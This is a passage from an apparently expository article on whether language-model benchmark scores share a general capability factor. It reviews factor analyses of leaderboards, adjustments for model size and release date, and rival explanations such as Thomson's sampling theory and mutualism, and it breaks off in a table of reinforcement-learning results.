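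Maimon and colleagues repeated their analysis using principal components, and the choice of method mattered more than it did for Arthur Jensen. Beyond the strongest dimension, the components matched the factors poorly, and the models' scores on corresponding dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73. They also compared both sets of scores with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For the 13 models in both datasets, the average of the eight factor scores correlated with the Arena ranking at 0.73, and the average component score at 0.28.

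This comparison puts the components at a disadvantage, because the first component captures most of what the tasks share and averaging it with seven others dilutes it, whereas each rotated factor carries part of what is shared. A plain average of the task scores predicted the Arena ranking better than either the components or the factors, with a correlation of about 0.86, so the factor analysis was unnecessary for that purpose.

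### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. They used 4,287 models' answers to about 20,700 questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The questions came from six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied difficult tasks), MATH Level 5, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge). Fitting all the questions at once was impractical, so the researchers drew hundreds of random samples, each with questions from all six benchmarks, fitted six rival structures to each sample, and combined the results.

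The first structure has a single general factor. The second has a separate, uncorrelated factor for each of the six benchmarks. The third lets those six factors correlate, and the fourth explains their correlations with a second-order general factor. The fifth is a bifactor structure, in which each question loads directly on both a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark, and none of the factors correlate. The sixth is a bifactor structure whose specific factors may correlate with one another.

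As a control, the researchers shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted the structures. A structure that captures what the benchmarks measure should fit the shuffled data much worse.

| Structure | CFI | RMSEA | CFI after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors | 0.34 | 0.090 | 0.11 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.059 | 0.76 |
| Six factors under a second-order factor | 0.80 | 0.054 | 0.78 |
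| Six correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.054 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.049 | 0.80 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.89 | 0.043 | 0.87 |

All six structures fall short of the 0.95 standard for CFI, but all except the first meet the standard for RMSEA. The results differ because single questions correlate weakly with one another, which keeps the misfit per restriction, and therefore the RMSEA, low. The table implies that even a null model with no correlations would have an RMSEA of only about 0.12. The single factor's RMSEA of 0.059 is therefore weaker evidence of good fit than it appears, and the CFI is more informative here.

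The null model, in which each benchmark measures its own unrelated ability, fits worst by far. Adding a single general factor removes about three-quarters of its misfit, and a bifactor model fits significantly better than every simpler model in every sample.

The shuffled results weaken the case for the more complex structures. The bifactor structure beats the single factor by 0.083 in CFI with the real benchmarks and by 0.037 with random groups of questions, so nearly half of its advantage comes from having more adjustable parameters. For the bifactor structure with correlated specific factors, the last in the table, that share is 87%. This structure also predicted held-out answers poorly. It gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than an incorrect one 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary bifactor structure.

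Six unrelated factors also reached 95%, so a general factor isn't needed to predict a model's answers to some of a benchmark's questions when its answers to others are available. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor structure, which they judged the best balance of fit, prediction and simplicity.

Most of the benchmarks measure little beyond the general factor. The researchers estimated how reliably each sample of questions measured each factor. The median reliability was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the factor specific to IFEval, 0.62 for the one specific to MATH, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for those specific to the other four benchmarks. A high GPQA score in this collection is therefore good evidence of a model's general standing but little evidence of any special talent for science.

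None of the structures explained all the dependence between questions. Hardy and colleagues checked pairs of questions for correlations that the factors did not explain, and found the same kinds in sample after sample. Overall, the structures underestimated how strongly the benchmarks are related. The clearest exception was the relationship between IFEval and MuSR, which they overestimated.

A habit that affects only some questions could make failures on those questions correlate, even among models of equal general ability. For example, if some models ignore instructions about answer format, they will fail many questions that require a particular format, whatever the subject.

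The general factor may be partly an artefact of the bifactor structure. In research on people, bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors and absorb this sort of leftover dependence. Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether bifactor models do the same with language models. They also caution that a good fit doesn't establish what the general factor is.

Replacing the leaderboard's average with an estimate of the general factor would preserve the broad order of models but change the order at the top, which attracts most of the attention. After adjusting for size, type of training and who submitted each model, the researchers got a ranking that correlated with the original at 0.86. About 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% did.

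### Components and categories in Epoch AI's data

The open models on that leaderboard are mostly small. For leading commercial models, the best-known analysis is Epoch AI's late-2025 principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. By parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were noise.

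The second component gives positive weights to agentic benchmarks, such as those that involve operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to two tests of vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The pattern is plausible, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence for the "contingent" world. But the component is borderline, and a name chosen after the result adds no evidence for it.

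Missing scores add to the doubt because Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar cases. The filled-in values repeat patterns already in the table, so the table may be more regular than complete data would be. For example, if a Claude model had no score on an agentic benchmark and its nearest neighbours were other Claude models, the estimate would make the Claude models look more alike than anyone had observed.

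Epoch AI has also compared correlations within and between categories, which bears directly on discriminant validity. It sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. (A note on the method gives the two numbers in the opposite order, but the main text says that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.)

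Spearman's correction from the first section shows that this difference is small. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at these medians, the abilities behind two categories would correlate at 0.68/0.79 = 0.86. Mathematical ability and coding ability would be distinguishable, but a model's position on one would largely predict its position on the other. A single factor still wouldn't fit, because it requires equal tetrad products, and these would be 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62 and 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46.

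The medians are too uncertain to answer the question. Some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, too few for even a rank correlation of 0.9 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The pairs also cover different periods. One benchmark has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so two benchmarks are more likely to rank them differently.

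### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Models | Battery | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three correlated factors | Factor model with poor fit |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | A general factor and one narrower factor | Factor model with acceptable fit |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor, 75% of variance | Factor model, with the number of factors from parallel analysis |
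| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eight uncorrelated factors | Factor model with stability checks |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | A general factor and six specific ones | Comparison of six factor models |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | One large component, one borderline | Description of components |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in which tests the batteries include. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of next-word prediction. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with worse scores on those tests and better scores on reasoning, which helped separate two of their factors. A battery without such tests can't produce a language-modelling factor, just as the coding factor disappeared from the earlier example when only one coding benchmark remained.

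The choice of models matters as much. Variants of one base model share its strengths and weaknesses, so a factor analysis that counts dozens of them as separate cases can make a pattern specific to that family look general. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the identity of the contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, twice as much as the model's architecture. Including both very weak and very strong models also raises every correlation, which makes a single factor look more dominant. Kearns and Zhu both ask whether that factor is anything more than model size.

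The percentages in the table also measure different things, so comparing them isn't enough to rank the studies by how general they found AI capability to be. The 75% is the share of variance in whole-benchmark scores that a common factor explains, while Epoch AI's half is the share that one component explains in a data table with many estimated entries. Burnell and colleagues' 82% is the share that three factors explain together. A factor fitted to single questions will usually explain less than one fitted to benchmark totals, because the luck and peculiarities of individual questions average out in a total.

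The two studies that compared a single-factor model with more complex models on large samples, by Ilić and Gignac and by Hardy and colleagues, both found a general factor and at least one narrower factor. This is reasonable evidence that a single common factor is too simple for those batteries, but that a general factor accounts for much of the pattern in the scores. Both studies used openly available models and tests that are now largely too easy for leading models. Researchers have too few scores to run the same analysis on leading models, because a confirmatory analysis needs many models scored on the same benchmarks.

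## Is the dominant factor more than model size and release date?

The studies that found a strong general factor pooled models that varied widely in size and release date. The Open LLM Leaderboard covers models with under one billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Epoch AI's data span several years. Larger and newer models do better on almost every benchmark, so the general factor might reflect little more than size or age and might disappear among models of the same generation.

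### How a shared trend produces one factor

Suppose twelve benchmarks have nothing in common except that their scores rise over time, and each correlates at 0.8 with release date. Among models released in the same month, a high score on one benchmark doesn't help predict scores on the others. But in a sample that spans several years, every pair correlates at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The first principal component then accounts for 67% of the variance, all tetrad differences are zero, and a single common factor, release date, fits the correlations perfectly.

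To check for this, researchers predict each benchmark's scores from release date and correlate the errors of those predictions. If benchmarks j and k correlate with each other at r_jk and with date d at r_jd and r_kd, the correlation that remains is

$$r_{jk\cdot d}=\frac{r_{jk}-r_{jd}\,r_{kd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{jd}^2)(1-r_{kd}^2)}}$$

In the example, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, so nothing remains. The same formula works for model size.

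Psychologists have this problem with age. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary correlates with height because both increase as children grow up. One solution is to test people of the same age. Tucker-Drob, Briley and colleagues (2014), in *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort*, studied 1,091 Scots, all born in 1936 and tested at about age 70. A general factor still accounted for 64% of the variance across four abilities, so the human general factor doesn't depend on mixing ages. AI researchers have no comparable cohort, because few models come out in any one month and many of those are related to each other.

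### A leaderboard is not a random sample

Statisticians usually treat test-takers as a sample from a larger population. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in this sense, partly because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests.

Selective release can hide a general factor by lowering the correlations between benchmarks. Mixing model generations has the opposite effect, because a shared trend raises the correlations and exaggerates the factor. Suppose a company trains many models whose scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.5, and releases the half with the higher average scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation among the released models is only 0.04. A model that is weak on one benchmark has to be strong on the other to be released, which cancels almost all of the positive relationship.

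Public leaderboards also contain many near-copies. Hardy and colleagues describe entries that are fine-tunes (models with some extra training), merges (which combine several models) or quantizations (compressed copies) of a few base models. They warn that treating these as independent makes results look too precise. The leaderboard's 4,576 models have 64 architectures, an average of 71.5 models each. In Hardy and colleagues' estimates, architecture accounts for about 7% of the variance in scores, leaving aside differences in benchmark difficulty. If every architecture had the same number of models, an average score from the leaderboard would be about as precise as one from

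$$\frac{4576}{1+70.5\times 0.074}\approx 740$$

independent models. This is still a large sample, but the calculation ignores every other way in which models can be related.

Deleting obvious copies from a set of models doesn't make the remaining models independent. *TokenPrint* (2026) introduces a "fingerprint" for tracing a language model's origins. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.33 between fine-tunes and their base models, 0.28 within a lineage, and 0.25 between successive generations, compared with 0.17 between unrelated models. The fine-tune figure comes from only three pairs, but successive generations were clearly more alike than unrelated models.

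*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the history of language models as an engineered trajectory, in which developers design each model to improve on its predecessors. A factor analysis of such a series describes the models that companies chose to build and release, so its results may not hold for models built in other ways.

### Adjusting for model size

Kearns tested whether size explains the dominant factor, using 4,395 models from the leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. This benchmark consists of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when the tasks were chosen. The subtasks include spotting sarcasm and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces.

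The subtasks had a mean rank correlation of 0.64. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve predicting a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. The curves accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance. After Kearns subtracted the predictions, the mean correlation fell to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 62% to 49% of the total variance.

Size has a bigger effect than this drop suggests. By the formula above, a fall from 0.64 to 0.48 implies that size accounts for about 31% of the variance in a typical subtask, so size alone would produce a correlation of 0.31, about half of the original 0.64. The other half comes from something that parameter count doesn't capture.

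Kearns also compared several factor models, each with five factors:

| Scores | Parameter count included | Shares of common variance for the largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

With raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the common variance, and 15 of the 19 subtasks loaded most strongly on it. Parameter count explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on this factor. Kearns concluded that both this factor and the general factor Ilić and Gignac had found were proxies for model size.

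The last row is Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model. Unlike the model in the first row, it lets parameter count influence the factors, which then influence the scores. It also transforms each score x to log((x − c)/(1 − x)), where c is the score that guessing would earn. This stretches the scale near its ends. If guessing earns 20%, a gain from 90% to 95% counts about three times as much as a gain from 50% to 55%.

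The dominant factor disappears in the structured model. The middle row of the table shows that transforming the scores, without including model size, breaks up the factor in almost exactly the same way. This contradicts Kearns's argument that including size shows the factor to be "illusory". The comparison shows that the 72% depended on the scale of the scores.

The three large factors are also compatible with a general one. The factor model allows them to correlate, and all three rise with parameter count (R² of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.42), so a second-order factor could lie behind them. They also appear in order of difficulty as models grow, with simple counting and parsing improving first, then sarcasm and causal judgement, and finally tasks that require tracking objects through many steps. Tests of very different difficulty can form separate factors even when they all measure one ability, so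 these factors may partly be levels of difficulty.

The fit statistics are mixed on whether the model should include size. RMSEA is slightly better without it, but AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise extra parameters, are better with it.

Kearns then tested how well the factors predict new subtasks. For each of the 19 subtasks, he estimated models' capabilities from the other 18, fitted a regression to the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured model's factors and 1.47 for principal components. The structured model's factors did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A single subtask accounts for about 70% of the gap in average error. A more sensitive test, which compares the two errors subtask by subtask, still gives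 a p-value of about 0.18 on Kearns's figures.

Predictions from parameter count alone had an error of 3.56, a result that matters more for whether the dominant factor is only size. With either method, scores on other subtasks predicted the top models' results far better than size did.

### Adjusting for release date

Developers of leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead of model size. He used the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks in his battery. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require many steps with tools. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure anything distinct from general capability.

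He fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. (By his computer's file records, he saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, but he deposited it publicly only later.)

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first factor is dominant | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| The first factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Supported |
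| Adjusting for date shrinks the first factor's share | At least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Loadings of at least 0.40 on a factor that parallel analysis keeps | Only one factor kept | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than an average does | An interval for the gain that excludes zero, and gains on most of the four benchmarks | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Supported with linear methods |

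Zhu extracted three factors because a single factor would, by definition, account for 100% of the common variance. The first factor's share was 74.5% before the date adjustment and 59.6% after it.

That drop is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice as large. Missing the 15-point threshold by 0.1 points also means little, because Zhu chose that threshold after misreading Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of correcting for size. He acknowledges the mistake but kept the threshold.

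The result also depends on what counts as a separate model. When Zhu kept one configuration per base model, which left 89 models, the first factor's share rose to 90.2% and the drop after adjustment grew to 24.1 points. In these data, then, near-duplicates made the dominant factor look weaker rather than creating it.

Krakauer made a similar adjustment with 19 models and five older benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After he removed the date trend, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer gives 0.82 as the average correlation before the adjustment, but that figure matches a larger set of eight benchmarks. A first component of 90% on these five implies an average correlation of about 0.87, which would mean date accounted for roughly two-thirds of the original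 correlation.

Krakauer also split the models by release period, which holds release date roughly constant without a regression. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later models. He interprets the drop to 64% as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. However, with only four models, even unrelated scores would usually give a first component that accounts for more than half of the variance.

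Larger datasets also indicate that release date matters a great deal but isn't the only factor. In another paper, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu estimated a single capability scale for 757 models and found a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) tested predictions of which of two systems would score higher on a benchmark, using 44 recent systems. Predictions based on the systems' scores on other benchmarks were right 83% of the time, compared with less than 75% for predictions based on release date. So even among recent systems, benchmark scores have information in common that release date doesn't provide.

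### One factor by one test, several by another

To test his last hypothesis, which was about prediction, Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, summarised either as a plain average or as three factors. He estimated the factors separately for each training portion of the data, so the models he was predicting couldn't influence them.

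Release date and model size alone accounted for 46% of the variance in the held-out economic scores. The plain average accounted for 77%, and the three factors for 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The average therefore predicts much better than date and size, but it misses some of the variance that the three factors capture.

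This is compatible with parallel analysis, which kept only one factor both before and after the date adjustment, because a second dimension can improve predictions and still be much too small to pass that test. With 96 models and twelve benchmarks, the second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.57 to pass, and it was 0.91.

The earlier battery of five maths and five coding benchmarks, in which parallel analysis missed the second ability, shows how this happens. The average of the other nine benchmarks would account for 74% of the variance in a held-out maths benchmark. Using separate averages for maths and coding would raise that to 82%. When parallel analysis keeps one factor, the data haven't established a second factor, but there may still be one.

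But the better predictions don't show that there is a distinct economic ability. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the average did, with a slightly larger mean gain of 0.048. Some of the economic benchmarks had closely related benchmarks among their predictors, such as Terminal-Bench Hard for Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu didn't run the stricter test of leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once. In his three-factor solution, the economic benchmarks do load most heavily on the same factor, but so does a test of factual knowledge.

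The gain also depends on the statistical method. It appeared with two linear methods but reversed with two tree-based ones, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups. With the tree-based methods, using three factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. These methods were less accurate overall, and 96 models is a small sample for them, so it is reasonable to trust the linear results more. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, so the gain is weaker evidence than the advance planning suggests.

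Zhu's first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the variance in held-out economic scores, but this is probably weaker evidence against a general factor than it looks. The figure is likely this low because he rotated the three factors and then computed predictors in a form that leaves out the correlations between them. This spreads most of what the benchmarks share across all three factors, leaving little in any one. In this analysis, the plain average is a better stand-in for general capability than the "first factor".

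### Does adjustment remove real capability?

Defenders of a general factor can reply that these adjustments remove part of what they are supposed to test. If larger models really are more capable, removing the effect of size removes real differences in capability. Zhu accepts that the same applies to release date. Newer models benefit from better data, algorithms and training, so the component he removed includes real progress.

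*Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a similar case, a general factor in dogs' performance on five tasks. The researchers checked whether the tasks correlated only because dogs get worse at all of them with age, and found that removing the effect of age left the factor structure unchanged. Yet of everything they measured, the general factor had the strongest relationship with age. An old dog's lower score on that factor may reflect a real loss of ability, even though the factor would exist without age differences.

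Kearns's numbers are what we would expect if the reply is right. Suppose there is a single real capability with a loading of 0.8 on every subtask, and it correlates at 0.7 with the logarithm of parameter count. The subtasks would correlate with one another at 0.64, and each would correlate with size at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. After adjusting for size, the correlation would be

$$\frac{0.64-0.56^2}{1-0.56^2}=0.48$$

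This is the drop in average correlation that Kearns found, and size would account for 49% of the variance in the capability, close to his 47%. Kearns's data contain smaller factors that this example leaves out, but the drop is not evidence that the original factor was spurious.

The shared variable in this calculation could also be the total scale of training, including the amount of data and computation, rather than a capability. Parameter count measures that scale only roughly, so adjusting for it leaves some of the effect of scale behind. If training scale raised every subtask score separately and correlated at 0.7 with parameter count, the correlations would again be 0.64 before the adjustment and 0.48 after it. The remaining correlation therefore shows that the factor is more than parameter count, but it doesn't prove that the factor is more than training scale.

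In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, a model with ten times as many parameters scored 1.05 units higher on the general factor and 0.52 units higher on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. On the other five benchmark-specific factors, the difference was at most 0.13 in either direction. The relationship with the general factor was also very stable, with a reliability of 0.97. These results fit the view that size improves a general capability, with an extra benefit for knowledge. They fit less well with the idea that size raises each benchmark score independently, which would not explain why its effects line up so closely with what the benchmarks share. But the results would look the same if the general factor were itself mostly a measure of training scale.

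Better data on training computation would help, but Zhu had this for only 58 models. Among these, adjusting for date reduced the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and computation reduced it by 9.3. The second drop can be smaller because the share is a ratio, which can rise if an adjustment shrinks the smaller factors more than the first one. The correlations that remain after an adjustment, and how well one benchmark still predicts another, are easier to interpret than changes in this share.

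Whether to adjust depends on the comparison. Someone measuring how much models improved between 2023 and 2026 shouldn't adjust for release date, because that would remove most of the improvement. But the trend over time doesn't help a company choose between two models released in the same month. The company needs to know whether the model with the higher index will also be better at its own tasks, and a correlation of 0.87 across several years of models may greatly overstate how likely that is.

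## What could make all the benchmarks rise together?

Model size and release date account for much, but not all, of the correlation between AI benchmarks. The simplest explanation for the rest is a general ability that every model has to some degree and that raises all its scores. The same correlations could also come from many unrelated skills, from skills that improve one another, or from developers who pay to improve everything at once. Factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. Training experiments are better at distinguishing them, because a researcher can train a model on one kind of task and see whether its other scores change.

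### Taking the latent trait literally

A reflective model treats the trait as the cause of the scores, and a formative model treats the index as made up of the scores. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives a formative example, socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves someone's status rather than resulting from it.

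They argue that anyone who estimates a latent trait has to believe that it exists. Suppose a test ranks John above Jane in intelligence. The statistical theory gives a probability that this ranking is wrong, which makes sense only if one of them really is more intelligent. Epoch AI makes the same assumption when it publishes an interval that probably contains a model's capability. If "capability" were just a name for the score on a particular battery, every new battery would define a new capability, and the ECI could not compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model that took different tests.

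A more careful sceptic could treat the ECI as a tool for predicting benchmark scores, with error bars for the uncertainty in those predictions. Borsboom and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the tool works, but the index could still predict well.

The reflective model assumes that the trait exists, and a good fit doesn't prove it. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher counted the results as answers to test questions. The data fit the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, perfectly. *Formative and Reflective Models* makes the related point that the Rasch model describes associations, so it fits equally well whether a trait causes the answers or the answers make up an index. The ECI's curve belongs to the same family as the Rasch model.

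Even a good fit to one factor doesn't show that the trait is a matter of degree. David Bartholomew showed that five personality factors produce the same correlations as six personality types, and that a single factor produces the same correlations as two types. Suppose half of all AI models are of a "reasoning" type and score 1.6 standard deviations higher on every benchmark than the other half, while within each half, scores on different benchmarks are unrelated. Every pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.64, and one factor with loadings of 0.8 fits perfectly. But a buyer choosing between two reasoning models couldn't use their scores on one benchmark to predict which would do better on another.

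Methodologists also disagree about whether formative indices measure anything. Borsboom and colleagues accept them as summaries, and note that a researcher can test whether socioeconomic status acts as a single variable in predicting health. Critics object that such an index mixes attributes that can vary independently and ignores the error in measuring each one. They would rather measure each attribute separately and reflectively. For AI, that would mean using several coding benchmarks to measure coding, several science benchmarks to measure science, and so on. Borsboom (2006) classes principal components as formative because test scores "cause" a component only in the sense that item scores cause their sum.

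Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) observe that many researchers automatically assume a reflective model, in which a latent trait causes the test scores. The alternatives they list include tests that draw on overlapping processes and tests whose underlying abilities affect one another directly. Either arrangement can produce exactly the same pattern of scores as a general ability would.

### Many small elements

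Godfrey Thomson used dice in 1916 to show that overlapping causes could produce Spearman's pattern of correlations. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out the later version of the argument, which Thomson called sampling theory. In this version, there are N independent elements of skill or knowledge, each with a variance of 1. In a language model, these might be keeping track of a variable, reading a table or knowing a chemical formula. Test i uses each element with probability pᵢ, and its score is the sum of those it uses.

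Test 1 uses about p₁N elements, so its variance is p₁N. Tests 1 and 2 have about p₁p₂N elements in common, and this is their covariance. Their correlation is therefore

$$r_{12}=\frac{p_1p_2N}{\sqrt{p_1N}\,\sqrt{p_2N}}=\sqrt{p_1p_2}$$

These correlations fit a one-factor model in which each benchmark's loading is √p, where p is the share of elements it uses. The tetrad differences are zero because r₁₂r₃₄ and r₁₃r₂₄ both equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄). If twelve benchmarks each use a random 64% of the same 1,000 elements, every pair correlates at about 0.64, although all twelve share only about five elements.

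*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) reports a simulation of this kind, with 1,000 imaginary people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. One factor described 48% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96. The one-factor model also passed the usual test of fit, with a χ² of 38.4 on 44 degrees of freedom, which implies perfect scores on two common fit indices (an RMSEA of 0 and a CFI of 1). Across a thousand repeats of the simulation, the factor described only 29% of the variance on average.

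Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed general ability without saying so. If every element can help with any test, Tredoux argues, the elements are just general ability "sliced and diced into pieces", and the proportions pᵢ are factor loadings under another name. The objection has some merit. Let T be the sum of all N elements. Its correlation with test i is pᵢN/√(pᵢN · N) = √pᵢ, which is exactly the test's loading. Removing T's contribution from tests 1 and 2 leaves a covariance of p₁p₂N − (p₁N)(p₂N)/N = 0 between them. So Thomson's model does contain a common factor, the sum T.

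But the total is the sum of its elements and has no effect on the scores beyond theirs. A model could gain any element without gaining the others. Two models with the same total could differ greatly on a narrow task that uses only a few elements, so an index could estimate the total quite well and still predict performance on such a task poorly.

Tredoux is also right that chance alone doesn't produce the pattern. If maths tests drew on one half of the pool and coding tests on the other, there would be two factors. That possibility makes sampling theory more plausible for AI, where the large studies found narrower factors beside the general one. *g, a Statistical Myth* concedes that Thomson's simplest version fits a single factor too well, since real intelligence tests fail the checks that its simulated tests passed.

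*Measuring mental capacity* compares Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of the brain. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking beyond correlations. If a few factors produce everything except noise, the noise-free scores must lie on a line or plane with as many dimensions as there are factors. Under Thomson's model, with more elements than tests, they can lie anywhere. Evaluators can average out the noise by rerunning an AI model many times, which is hard to do with people. But any skill specific to one benchmark would also move the scores off the plane, so this check could rule out only a factor model without such skills.

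### Abilities that help one another

In the mutualism model, separate abilities become correlated as they grow. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, borrow the mathematics from ecology, where species can benefit one another. Language helps a child to think, for example, and thinking helps the child to learn language. Ability xᵢ grows according to

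$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_ix_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j}{K_i}$$

The first term is ordinary growth at rate aᵢ towards a limit Kᵢ. The second adds the help from every other ability, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of ability j's effect on ability i. Growth stops when

$$x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\,x_j$$

so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. The limits Kᵢ can be completely uncorrelated across people and the final abilities will still correlate.

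Even slight help between abilities can make them all correlate. With twelve abilities and M = 0.0703 for every pair, each ability gains about 7% of the level of every other, and every pair correlates at 0.64. Van der Maas and colleagues note that when all the effects are equal, the correlations exactly match those of a one-factor model with equal loadings.

Something similar could happen when a developer trains a language model, since a model that reads better may learn more from each mathematics text. If so, correlations between abilities should be weak early in training and strengthen later. The psychologist Gilles Gignac used the same prediction to argue against mutualism in people, claiming that the general factor is already stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and a co-author published a rebuttal. AI developers could test the prediction far more directly, because they save copies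 of their models throughout training.

### Causes outside the model

In Epoch AI's "contingent" world, the common cause of the benchmark scores is the developer's investment. A developer with more money, staff and data improves its models at mathematics, coding and science through unrelated pieces of work. A reflective model with investment as its latent variable would be correct in this world.

Epoch AI finds examples of both worlds in AI's history. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Developers now spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which looks like the contingent world. But they might make the same investment in the "deep" world of one ability if specialised training also improved performance on other tasks.

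Practice on test-like tasks is another possible common cause. Krakauer points out that AI companies optimise their models for known benchmarks, a feedback loop that psychological testing lacks. Even if a model has never seen the questions, practice at working through short problems and stating a final answer in the expected form could raise its scores on dozens of benchmarks that reward these skills, in which case the resulting factor would reflect skill at taking benchmarks.

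### What each explanation predicts

We can't tell from comparisons between models what would happen if one model changed. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the problem with Einstein. We could make him taller with platform shoes, and he could then reach a higher shelf, just as a taller man could. We know of nothing comparable for intelligence, so a factor that describes differences between people may not describe anything that operates within one person.

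With AI models, training plays the role of the shoes. Suppose all benchmarks correlate at 0.64, and training on one raises its score by one standard deviation. The explanations predict different gains on each of the others:

| Explanation | What training changes | Gain on each other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | The ability itself | 1.00 |
| One general ability | A skill specific to the benchmark | 0 |
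| Thomson's elements | Every element the benchmark uses | 0.64 |
| Mutualism, twelve abilities | The limit of one ability | 0.24 |
| Separate abilities, shared funding | One ability | 0 |

Raising a general ability should raise each benchmark score in proportion to its loading on that ability. If training raises one score and leaves the others unchanged, this shows that a score can rise without any rise in general ability, and an index that includes that score will rise too. This result doesn't rule out a general ability, because the training may have taught only a specific skill.

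### Training on one domain

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, and researchers have used it for many such experiments since 2025. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks. These are some of the scores before and after training:

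| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
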